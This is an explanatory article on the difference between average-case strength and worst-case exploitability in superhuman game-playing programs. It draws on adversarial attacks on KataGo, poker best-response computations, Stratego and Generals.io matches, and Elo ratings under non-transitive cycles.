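# Average-case strength and worst-case exploitability as meanings of superhuman play

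## Two meanings of playing better than humans

People usually call a game-playing program superhuman once it beats the best human players, as programs now do in chess, Go and two-player poker. Such a program can still lose to a weak player. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far above the level of human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. A member of the team who was a novice at Go then played the new program and beat it. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it held a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

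The attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacking program. Game theorists call this kind of cycle non-transitivity. If the attacking program were simply better at Go than KataGo, it would beat novices too, so Wang and colleagues take the cycle as a sign that it wins by exploiting a specific weakness. They concede that the test was flawed because the program chose its moves as though its human opponents were KataGo, but they doubt that a better model of people would have helped it much. A program trained only to beat one fixed program is usually called an adversary, and the fixed program is called its victim.

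"Superhuman" can refer to average-case strength, meaning that a program wins more games against strong opponents than any human would, or to worst-case strength, meaning that no opponent can reliably beat it. KataGo meets the first standard by a wide margin but fails the second. It had presumably failed the second for years before anybody noticed, since Go players had been practising against it since 2019. The two standards also diverge in poker, where a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run may win less from weak players than a riskier one, as Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) point out in *StratFormer*.

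### Definitions

Both meanings have exact definitions for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Go and chess are zero-sum if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and so is two-player poker if the payoff is the chips won.

A strategy specifies the probability of each permitted move in every situation a player might face. The situation includes only what the player can see, so a poker strategy can depend on the player's own cards and the betting so far but not on the opponent's cards. A program with fixed settings is a strategy in this sense, even though nobody could write out all the probabilities.

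Let u(s, t) be the payoff that a player with strategy s can expect against an opponent with strategy t, averaged over the luck of the cards and any randomness in the two strategies. Average-case strength needs one further ingredient, a population D that gives each possible opponent a probability:

> average-case strength of s = the average of u(s, t) over opponents t drawn from D

Depending on the game, people report this number as a win rate, winnings per hand or a rating. It has no meaning unless they specify D.

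The worst case does away with the population. Suppose instead that the opponent knows s completely and picks the reply that leaves its user with the least. That reply is the best response to s, written b(s). To say how bad the outcome is, one needs a benchmark, and Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard one, the game value v:

> v = max over s of min over t of u(s, t) = min over t of max over s of u(s, t)

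The left-hand expression describes a player who has to reveal a strategy first and therefore prepares for the worst reply. The right-hand expression describes a player who sees the opponent's strategy before choosing. One would expect the better-informed player to do better, but in a two-player zero-sum game with randomisation allowed the two come out equal. That common number is the expected result when both sides play optimally. A strategy that reaches the left-hand maximum is an equilibrium strategy, and it secures at least v against every opponent. The shortfall of any other strategy is its exploitability:

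> exploitability of s = v − u(s, b(s))

An equilibrium strategy has exploitability zero. In a symmetric game, or one in which the players alternate seats, v is also zero, so exploitability is the amount a best response wins per game. Caen and colleagues measure exploitability as the extra payoff the opponent can get above its equilibrium result, which gives the same number in a zero-sum game.

An average cannot be lower than the worst case, so a strategy with exploitability e earns at least v − e on average against any population. However, a good average does not guarantee low exploitability. A strategy can beat everyone in D by a wide margin and still lose every game to an opponent outside D, which is roughly what happened to KataGo.

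Exploitability is a crude measure in games like chess and Go. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. The strong program is the better player, yet both have the maximum exploitability, because a best response beats either of them every time. Nobody can compute a best response in Go, so a trained adversary also gives only a lower bound on its victim's exploitability. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how much training it takes to learn to beat a program.

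Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) use three standards weaker than zero exploitability in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* A Go program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. Training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computation. More speculatively, the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by using more computation per move. A program could meet all three standards and still be beatable in principle.

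### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out by hand. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the game value is 0. In this example, a population plays rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time.

Someone who always plays paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, earning an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 per round against this population. No strategy does better against it. But the best response to constant paper is constant scissors, which wins every round, so the exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible.

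A player who picks each move with probability one third earns exactly 0 on average against this population and against any other opponent. This is the equilibrium strategy, and its exploitability is 0.

A player can also mix the two strategies, choosing with equal probability between paper and a uniformly random move. This player chooses paper two thirds of the time, and rock and scissors one sixth of the time each. Its average result is half of +0.25, or +0.125. The best response is still constant scissors, which beats paper two thirds of the time and loses to rock one sixth of the time, for an average profit of 0.5.

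| Strategy | Average against this population | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always paper | +0.25 | 1 |
| Even mixture of the two | +0.125 | 0.5 |
| Uniformly random | 0 | 0 |

Constant paper ranks first by average-case strength, and random play ranks last. Ranking by exploitability reverses the order. In mixtures of these two strategies, every increase of 0.01 in average winnings comes with an increase of 0.04 in exploitability.

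The averages in the table also depend on the population of opponents. If half the population played scissors, a quarter rock and a quarter paper, constant paper would lose an average of 0.25 per round, but the exploitability column would not change.

A single round makes the conflict between the two meanings look sharper than it has to be, because it leaves no time to learn about the opponent. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) used games of 1,000 rounds and a pool of 43 programs from two competitions around 2000, some of them deliberately weak. It scored each program by its average winnings against the pool and by the most that any single member of the pool could win from it.

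A program that always plays rock lost an average of 610 points per game, and all 1,000 against its worst opponent. Greenberg, which won the second competition, predicts its opponent's next move from the history of play. It won an average of 288 points and lost fewer than 4 to its worst opponent in the pool, so a player that adapts can do well on both measures. Lower down, the ranking again depends on the measure. PhasenBott averaged more points than Biopic (232 against 196), but lost 112 to its worst opponent, compared with only 37 for Biopic.

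A player's worst opponent may be outside the pool it was tested against. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning programs against each of the 43 players in their pool separately, the players' average worst loss rose from 316 to 420 points. They hold that neither measure is sufficient on its own, and that a good player should both win a lot and be hard to exploit.

### KataGo, self-play and search

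In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. At the end, each side scores the points it occupies or surrounds, and the second player gets a few extra points, often 7.5, to compensate for moving second.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the original KataGo. Its core is a neural network that takes in a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy is a probability for each possible next move, in effect a guess at which moves are promising. The value is an estimate of the chance of winning. (Further outputs, such as a forecast of who will end up owning each point, help the network to learn faster.)

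The program could just play the move with the highest policy probability. Normally it searches first, with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at every point taking the move c with the highest score:

> V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(steps spent on all the alternatives here) / (1 + N(c))

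V(c) is the average value, for the player to move, of the positions examined so far after move c, P(c) is the policy probability, and N(c) is the number of steps that have gone through c. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The rest favours moves that have a high policy probability but that few steps have gone through. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position, runs the network on it and updates the averages along the path. Roughly speaking, once the steps run out, the program plays the move that the most steps went through.

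Each of these steps is called a visit, and more visits per move normally mean stronger play. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional with no search and needed about 128 visits to play better than any human. Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman threshold at 64 visits for a network from December 2023. Both estimates are extrapolated from ratings, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. At ten million visits, a move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

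KataGo learned by playing itself with search, starting from random moves and using no human games. Training then pushes the policy towards the moves the search favoured and the value towards the actual winner, and the improved network plays the next batch of games. Wu's main run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. A new network replaced the current one only if it won at least 100 of 200 test games against it. This test measures average-case strength against a single opponent.

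There was some theoretical reason to hope that self-play would also limit worst-case exploitability, because idealised versions of it provably converge to an equilibrium. No such proof exists for self-play as it is used in practice, and it may fail to converge in games with cycles, such as rock-paper-scissors.

"KataGo" refers to a series of networks. Volunteers have run the training since November 2020. As of April 2026, KataGo's training site listed 944 networks and about 95 million training games, and stronger networks were still appearing. A result against KataGo is therefore for one network at one number of visits, and it may not hold for the next network.

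### Heads-up poker

Heads-up means that only two people play. In Texas hold'em, one player starts the hand with a small forced bet, the small blind, and the other with a bet normally twice that size, the big blind. They swap these roles after every hand. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then deals five shared cards face up, first three together and then two more one at a time. The players bet before the shared cards and again after each of the three deals. In each round of betting, a player can fold and give up the pot, call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins.

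The rules of limit hold'em fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises, while no-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all of their chips. The extra betting options make the worst case much harder to measure. Timbers and colleagues count roughly 10^14 decision points in heads-up limit, where computing an exact best response is barely feasible. They count about 10^160 in heads-up no-limit, where computing one is infeasible, as it is in Go.

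Researchers usually report poker results in thousandths of a big blind won or lost per hand (mbb per hand). With a big blind of $100, a player who wins 50 mbb per hand makes $5 a hand on average. For reference, a player who folds every hand immediately loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 750 mbb per hand. No opponent can win more than that against this strategy, so its exploitability is also 750 mbb per hand. Some papers use NashConv, which adds the results for the two seats instead of averaging them, so the table in Timbers and colleagues gives 1.50 big blinds for the player who always folds. Halving a NashConv figure makes it comparable with exploitability per hand.

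## What match results and ratings show

Claims of superhuman play usually rest on a match against leading humans or on first place in a public ranking. Both measure average-case strength. How much these results show about the worst case depends on who the opponents were, how many games they played and whether they were looking for weaknesses.

### Matches against leading humans

In January 2017, a poker program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against four professionals over 20 days. It won an average of 147 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand and beat all four. Brown and Sandholm (2018), who created Libratus, report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that an evenly matched program would do this well in only about 2 of 10,000 attempts, assuming the hands are independent. The professionals compared notes in the evenings to find weaknesses,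 and every night Libratus computed better replies to bet sizes they had used often.

A program that stays the same throughout a match gives a human more of a chance to exploit it. Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, is such a program. In this board game, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each, and the rank of a piece stays hidden until it fights another piece. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe how they trained Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars. (An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, came out in November 2025 and claimed a "vastly superhuman level". *Nature* published the work in 2026.)

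Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Sokota and colleagues told him the program would not adapt to him. They spread the games over three weeks so he could prepare in between, and paid him $100 for each win on top of a fixed fee. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. An evenly matched program would have less than a 3 in 10,000 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. That figure assumes the games were independent, but Niemeijer was changing his play during the match.

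The record of DeepMind's DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program, suggests that these conditions affect results. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games (84%) on the website Gravon in April 2022. According to Sokota and colleagues, most of the player base had left the site by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know that they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy. They therefore had no reason to repeat a trick that had worked. At the 2023 world championship, against a different population, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 (68%), and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. This account comes from a rival team, but the two records are hard to reconcile without some such explanation.

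In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares these can move to, and they win by capturing the king. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) tested their program Obscuro in a 20-game match against the top-ranked player on chess.com. The match took two days, so the human could analyse the first ten games overnight. Obscuro won 16 to 4. Because there were so few games, an exact 95% confidence interval for its win rate is wide, from about 56% to 94%.

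| Program and game | Opponents | Games | Wins–losses–draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | Niemeijer | 20 | 15–1–4 |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | Visitors to the 2025 world championship | 40 | 38–2–0 |
| Ataraxos, Barrage Stratego | Three of the four top-ranked players | 200 | 122–64–14 |
| Obscuro, Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | 20 | 16–4–0 |
| Obscuro, Fog of War chess | Players rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97–3–0 |
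| Obscuro, Fog of War chess | Previous best program | 1,000 | 834–133–33 |

None of these opponents was a program trained to beat Ataraxos or Obscuro. Sokota and colleagues report no such test in their main text or methods, and Zhang and Sandholm report none in their experimental section. A champion with three weeks and a financial incentive is a better test of the worst case than a stranger who plays one game. Still, 20 games is not many for finding a weakness, since KataGo's weakness went unnoticed through years of practice games.

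Niemeijer had more time against Ataraxos in Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side. He first lost 26 and won 21 of 50 games against a version that does not search. He then lost 31 and won 14 of 50 games against the full version, which searches but sets up its pieces the same way and has a similar style. If he learned anything useful in the first series, it was not enough to offset the benefit of search.

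Matches between two versions of a program have a similar limitation. Obscuro never randomises between more than three moves, and it always plays its preferred move in positions it evaluates as risky. The version with this restriction scored 70.2% over 1,000 games against a version without it. Zhang and Sandholm explain, however, that anyone who knew a player's moves in advance would essentially be playing ordinary chess against a player still in the fog. The unrestricted version did not know its opponent's moves in advance, so the match does not show whether the restriction makes Obscuro easier to exploit.

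### Two months on a public ladder

Generals.io is an online strategy game on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player has a base, called a general, and an army that grows faster the more territory the player holds. Players see only their own cells and the ones next to them. Both players move at the same time, every half second. Whoever captures the other's general wins.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a neural network for seven days on four graphics processors by having it play against its current self. They then froze the network and entered it in the Generals.io one-on-one ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026, using two accounts to collect games faster.

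One of the two accounts came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with this period. Its lead over the next player ranged from 2.7 to 20.4 rating points, and its rating peaked at 121.9, while no other player exceeded 107.9 in those standings. Straka and colleagues caution that the standings are one continuous record rather than ten independent tests. The site also calculates ratings by subtracting three times the uncertainty from its estimate of a player's skill, so a player's rating will tend to rise with more games even if the player doesn't improve.

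To check the ranking, they recomputed everyone's rating from the 173,776 ranked games of those two months. They merged accounts whose owners confirmed that they had several. One of the methods was Elo, the rating system familiar from chess, in which a 200-point lead implies a score of about 76%. Elo has a setting K that controls how far one game can move a rating, so a smaller K makes the rating reflect a longer stretch of play. The agent came first with every setting, but the confidence varied a great deal:

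| Setting | Lead over the next player | Chance that another player rates at least as high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K = 10 | 154 points | 0.3% |
| K = 20 | 137 points | 6% |
| K = 40 | 156 points | 25% |

The chances come from repeating the calculation on random resamples of the 62 days. They fall to 0.2%, 3% and 11% when the comparison includes only the 571 other players with at least 100 games. A second rating system, OpenSkill, gave a probability of 98% to 99% that the agent was stronger than all 571. That probability dropped to between 65% and 72% when Straka and colleagues let the uncertainty about a player's strength grow during breaks from playing, but the agent still ranked first.

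The agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The games against humans break down as follows:

| Opponent's rating | Games | Agent's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 and above | 158 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |

The overall score therefore depends on who happened to be online. The program would have scored about 70% against the top group alone and 88% against the bottom group alone. A third of its games were against the same two people.

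The agent won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, one of the two highest-rated humans and, in the community's view, the best player of all time. Against shimatetsu, the other, it won 32 and lost 18. Both totals include a few games that the same frozen network played after the two months were over. The lead over Mithraaaa is far too large to be luck, with or without those games. The result against shimatetsu is less certain. An evenly matched program would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time, but within the two months the agent won only 25 of 42, and an evenly matched program would do at least that well about 14% of the time. The evidence that the agent is better than shimatetsu therefore relies on the eight later games, of which it won seven.

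Straka and colleagues list four results that "are the sense in which we call the agent superhuman": first place in every weekly standing, first place under every recomputed rating, a winning record against every rating group, and significant leads over each of the two strongest humans. This definition is clear, and all of it concerns average-case strength against the people and programs that played on one site.

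None of the four records involves a program trained to beat the agent. The 256 games against Mithraaaa come closest to a worst-case test, because an expert facing a fixed opponent has plenty of time to find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Mithraaaa still won only 26% of them. There is some reason to want a harder test, because the agent learned from wins and losses alone. Straka and Schmid also rewarded their earlier Generals.io program for gaining territory and troops, because without those rewards self-play had settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The new agent beat that program in 22 of 23 games (the one loss was a connection failure), but this record also covers only one opponent.

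The supplement also estimates that an opponent would need a rating of 132, well above that of any human on the ladder, to win half of its games against the agent. This extrapolation assumes that an opponent's chances depend only on its rating, which is not true of an adversary trained to beat the agent.

### Winnings against a near-equilibrium poker program

Another way to test a program is to have it play a single very strong opponent. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) offer such a test for heads-up no-limit hold'em. They work for GTO Wizard, which sells poker training tools, and the opponent is the company's own program, GTO Wizard AI. It is designed to play close to an equilibrium strategy and does not adjust to its opponent. In 2022 it won by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands against Slumbot, which had won the last annual competition for poker programs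 in 2018. Provost and colleagues describe GTO Wizard AI's exploitability as close to zero, but a win over Slumbot cannot establish that, particularly since they consider Slumbot exploitable.

In poker, luck can easily swamp a difference in skill over a few thousand hands. The benchmark therefore uses AIVAT, a method that Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) introduced in a paper of the same name. It starts from a rough estimate of how much a position is worth and uses this estimate to subtract the effect of each random event:

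> adjusted result = chips won − sum over random events of (estimated value after the event − average estimated value over all its possible outcomes)

Suppose a player's estimated average winnings are zero before the deal and rise to 3 big blinds when the player gets two aces. AIVAT then subtracts 3 big blinds from the result of that hand. After a poor deal, it adds to the result instead. Over all possible deals, weighted by their probabilities, these corrections average out to zero even if the estimates are bad, so the method never favours either player in the long run. Better estimates remove more of the luck. AIVAT can also correct for the random choices of a player whose strategy is known, and average over the other hands that player might have held. Provost and colleagues say that it cuts the standard deviation to about a third, which makes one hand as informative as ten without it.

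A number of language models each played 5,000 hands in tests in March 2026. The best, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 160 mbb per hand, while GPT-4, from 2023, lost 1,362. The tests also included some trivial strategies. One that folds every hand unless it can check, meaning continue without paying, lost 646 mbb per hand, with a standard deviation of 33.

Since the exploitability of always folding is 750 mbb per hand, the benchmark understates it by about 100. The reason is presumably that a near-equilibrium player sometimes folds weak hands from the small blind, whereas a best response would raise with every hand and take the big blind each time. More generally, let t* be an equilibrium strategy for the opponent. A best response leaves the player with at most as much as t* does, so

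> v − u(s, t*) ≤ v − u(s, b(s)) = exploitability of s

A player's losses to an equilibrium player give only a lower bound on its exploitability, and the bound can be very loose. In rock-paper-scissors, a benchmark based on these losses would rank always playing paper equal to the equilibrium strategy, since both break even on average against a uniformly random opponent.

Provost and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and distinguish two kinds of mistake. A player can make a move that loses value even against a perfect opponent, or choose among reasonable moves with the wrong frequencies. The benchmark detects only the first kind, because an equilibrium opponent does not exploit wrong frequencies. GPT-5.3, for example, re-raised before the shared cards only with its very best hands, so a human who noticed this could fold to most of its re-raises. The researchers suspect that the language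 models are "likely highly exploitable" for reasons like this, but they have not measured exploitability.

The benchmark also doesn't measure success against weak players. The best possible long-run score against an exact equilibrium strategy is zero, and a program that wins a lot from beginners could score the same zero as one that wins only a little. A program that is good at exploiting beginners might even score below zero, if it learned habits that lose money against the equilibrium strategy.

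### Elo ratings and cycles

Average results have a further problem when opponents form a cycle. Elo gives each player i a single number R(i), and predicts that player i will score the following against player j, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0:

> 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i)) / 400))

In the Elo system, a score of 97% corresponds to a rating lead of about 604 points. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 97% of the time, and each pair plays equally often. A would have to be rated 604 points above B, B 604 above C, and C 604 above A, which is impossible. Each player wins half of its games overall, so the best-fitting ratings are equal, and Elo predicts a 50% score in all three match-ups, even though each is almost completely one-sided.

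In practice, a pool rarely contains the three sides of a cycle in equal numbers, which makes the problem harder to notice. Consider a program that beats 99 ordinary opponents every time and loses 97% of its games to one adversary. If it plays everyone equally often, its average score is

> (99 × 100% + 1 × 3%) / 100 = 99.03%

If the opponents all had the same rating, this score would put the program about 800 points above them. With that lead, it should beat the adversary in 99 games out of 100, but it wins only 3. Without the adversary, its average would be 100%, so the most informative result in the pool lowers the average by less than one percentage point. The same program would average only 51.5% if half of its games were against the adversary.

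Hidden information can also make Elo less accurate, though less severely than adversaries do. Sokota and colleagues call Elo "useful but flawed" for Stratego. Good Stratego players randomise a lot, which can make the gap between two players smaller than one would predict from their results against a third player of intermediate skill.

### Do cycles disappear at the top?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued roughly that cycles mostly affect weak players. They hypothesized that if all the strategies for a game are arranged by skill from bottom to top, with the width at each level representing how many strategies beat each other in cycles, the shape resembles a spinning top. The bottom is narrow because there is little variety in ways of losing to everyone. The middle is wide because players with different styles can counter one another.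 The shape narrows again towards the top because there are fewer and fewer ways to play well enough.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on small games, including Connect Four and Go on tiny boards, with search programs of varying strength. They also used data from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. In each sample they computed an equilibrium mixture of the available strategies, removed the strategies in that mixture, and repeated this on the rest. The groups they removed tended to be small among the best strategies and larger among those of middling strength. They also proved that a game contains extremely long cycles if players can exchange enough information through their moves before the result is settled, as they can in Go.

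If the hypothesis held at the skill level of today's programs, average-case strength would be a reasonable guide to the worst case, since few strategies would beat a program that beat every strong opponent. Go is a difficult case for this view because KataGo, though strong, loses to an adversary that loses to a novice KataGo can beat.

The conflict is sharper in the hypothesis's formal model, which divides strategies into layers so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A cycle must therefore stay within one layer, so KataGo, the adversary and the novice all belong to the same layer. A professional who beats the novice and loses to KataGo must be in that layer too, because a player from a higher layer would beat KataGo and a player from a lower one would lose to the novice. That layer therefore contains nearly the whole range of human skill at Go.

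This does not refute the looser form of the hypothesis. A perfect player cannot lose from a winning position, but KataGo may be far better than any human and still far from perfect play, so the narrow part of the top could begin somewhere above it. Nobody knows how far up the narrowing starts, so it offers little reassurance about programs that are merely superhuman.

The choice of sample may also explain why the cycles looked so small near the top. Search programs of different strengths are not trying to exploit each other, so a collection of them will rarely contain an adversary. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) had raised the related objection that a program's average score against a pool depends on which opponents people happened to include. A developer can raise the score by adding copies of an opponent the program beats, even though the copies add no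 new information.

Their remedy, Nash averaging, treats the choice of program as a game. Two players each pick a program from the pool, and the payoff depends on how well one program does against the other. The equilibrium gives each program a weight, and a program's score is its average result against the weighted pool. Suppose that the 99 ordinary opponents in the earlier example are identical, and that each matchup in the cycle is equally one-sided. The strong program and the adversary then each get a weight of one third, and the 99 opponents share the remaining third. All the programs score the same, and adding 900 more copies of the ordinary opponent would not change that.

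Nash averaging thus solves the problem of copies and gives the adversary appropriate weight, but it cannot account for an adversary that is missing from the pool. If the adversary is removed from the example, the strong program beats everyone else, so it receives all the weight and ranks alone at the top. Anyone who evaluated KataGo this way before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary would have had no such opponent to include.

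## Computed worst cases in poker and solved games

In some games, a computer can work out the best response to a program and calculate how much that response wins, so measuring the program's worst case doesn't depend on finding the right opponent. Researchers have done this for limit hold'em. In no-limit hold'em, they can only show that the worst-case loss is at least a certain amount. In a few simpler games, a solver can check every move.

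### How to compute a best response

The computation covers the whole game tree, meaning every possible deal and every possible sequence of moves. It starts from the ends of the tree and works backwards:

1. At each end point, take every hand the opponent might hold. Multiply the chips won or lost against that hand by the probability that the deal and the opponent's strategy lead there, and add up the results.
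2. Wherever the opponent or the dealer acts, add up the values of the branches.
3. Wherever the best-responding player acts, keep the action with the highest value. This player can't see the opponent's cards, so one action has to serve against all the hands the opponent might hold.

The value at the start of the tree is what the best response wins. Computing this value for each seat and averaging the two gives the exploitability per hand.

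For example, suppose there are 2 chips in the pot at the end of a hand and the opponent bets 1 more. The opponent has a strong hand half of the time and a weak hand the other half, always bets the strong hand, and bluffs with half of the weak ones. The player can only beat the weak hand. The opponent bets a strong hand with probability 0.5 and a weak one with probability 0.25, so calling is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = +0.25 chips. Folding is worth 0, so the best response is to call. If the opponent bluffed with only a fifth of the weak hands, calling would be worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.2 chips, and the best response would be to fold. If the opponent bluffed with a third of them, calling and folding would both be worth 0.

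Limit hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 game states. A computer that examined three billion of them per second would need ten years to go through them all. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) cut the time for a best-response calculation to just over a day on 72 processors.

Johanson and colleagues' most important change relies on the opponent not seeing the player's cards. The opponent's likely hands are therefore the same whatever the player holds, except that the two can't hold the same card. This lets the program look up the opponent's strategy once instead of up to 1,326 times, once for each pair of cards the player might have. They estimate that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster. They also sorted the hands by strength instead of comparing every pair of hands, and treated deals that differ only in their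 suits as one deal, which made the tree 21.5 times smaller. Finally, they split the tree into 24,570 parts that separate processors could work on at the same time.

Savings on this scale make no difference in no-limit hold'em, where the choice among thousands of bet sizes raises the number of decision points from about 10^14 to about 10^160.

### Polaris and the 2010 competition

In 2008, a program called Polaris became the first to win a meaningful match against professionals at heads-up limit hold'em. It used five strategies. Johanson and colleagues later computed the best response to each one, and these responses won between 227 and 264 mbb per hand. That is about a third of the 750 that a player who folds every hand would lose. A rule of thumb among professionals is that a strong player should aim to win 50. Polaris thus beat professionals even though a best response could win around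 five times that target against it. Johanson and colleagues doubt, however, that anyone could win the full amount without knowing the strategy in advance.

They also measured programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table shows how some of them did against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, and how much a best response would win from them, both in mbb per hand:

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
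| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperborean | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper narrowly beat Hyperborean despite being more than twice as exploitable. PULPO won the event that ranked programs by total winnings, and it was almost three times as exploitable as Hyperborean. Its designers had not been trying to approximate an equilibrium. The top programs had similar match results, and none was close to unexploitable.

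The gap can be even larger in a toy game. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a program for Leduc poker, which has only six cards and two rounds of betting. The program lost 0.72 chips per game to a near-equilibrium program. A best response would have won about 2.4 chips per game from it, slightly more than a best response would win from a player who picks moves at random.

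Most poker programs of the time were exploitable because their developers had solved a simplified game. In a technique called card abstraction, they grouped similar hands and computed an equilibrium for a game in which a player can't tell the hands in a group apart. In tests by Johanson and colleagues, simplified games with more groups generally led to less exploitable strategies. But as the solver ran longer on the same simplified game, exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then slowly rose, even though the strategy kept getting closer to an equilibrium of the simplified game. The developers would have missed this rise without calculating exploitability in the real game exactly.

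### Cepheus and a lifetime of poker

The remedy in limit hold'em was to avoid card abstraction. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2015 paper in *Science*, describes Cepheus, a program that covers the full game.

Cepheus was computed using CFR+, a faster form of counterfactual regret minimisation. Two strategies play each other repeatedly. At each decision point, the computer tracks the regret for each action, which is how much more that action would have earned than the strategy did, and shifts the strategy towards actions with high regret. Over many rounds, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. The computation took 68 days on 4,800 processors, and compression reduced the storage it needed from 262 terabytes to 11.

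The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand, compared with 135 for the best program of 2010. Since this is not exactly zero, Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved, and they give the word a precise meaning. They imagine someone who plays the best response to Cepheus without a single mistake, for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years:

> 200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands

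The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. The average over n hands has a standard deviation of 5 / √n, and a normally distributed result falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value one time in 20. The threshold is therefore

> 1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or about 1 mbb per hand

If a strategy's exploitability is below this number, a lifetime of perfect play against it is not enough to show with 95% confidence that it is exploitable. Cepheus's exploitability is 0.986 mbb per hand, so a perfect opponent would expect to finish a lifetime of play about 60,000 big blinds ahead, with a standard deviation of about 39,000. Cepheus would still come out ahead roughly 6% of the time.

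The threshold depends on how noisy the results are. If AIVAT cut the standard deviation to a third here too, about eight years would be enough instead of 70. Either way, this is a much stronger claim than a win over any number of professionals, because it covers every possible opponent. Cepheus is an exception among the programs people call superhuman because its worst case is known and is almost as good as perfect play.

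### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

Nobody can compute a program's exact exploitability in no-limit hold'em, but a lower bound is feasible. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a simple way to get one, called local best response. It plays ordinary hands against a program and can look up how the program would act with any cards.

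The method first calculates the opponent's range, the probability of each pair of cards the opponent might hold. At the start of a hand, all pairs that don't conflict with its own cards are equally likely. After each action by the opponent, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each pair by the probability that the opponent would take that action with it, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. If the opponent would raise with two aces every time and with a seven and a two only a tenth of the time, a raise makes the aces ten times more likely relative to the seven and two. This calculation is exact because the opponent is a program whose strategy is available.

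Local best response then looks just one action ahead. It assumes that if the opponent doesn't fold immediately, both players will check or call until the end of the hand. Let w be its chance of winning against the opponent's range over all the ways the remaining shared cards could come, and c the number of chips it needs to call. The value of calling, relative to folding, is

> w × pot − (1 − w) × c

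For a bet or raise of a chips on top of a call, it also computes the probability f that the opponent folds. The opponent will tend to fold weaker hands, so local best response updates the range again and gets a new chance of winning w′ against the hands that remain:

> f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)]

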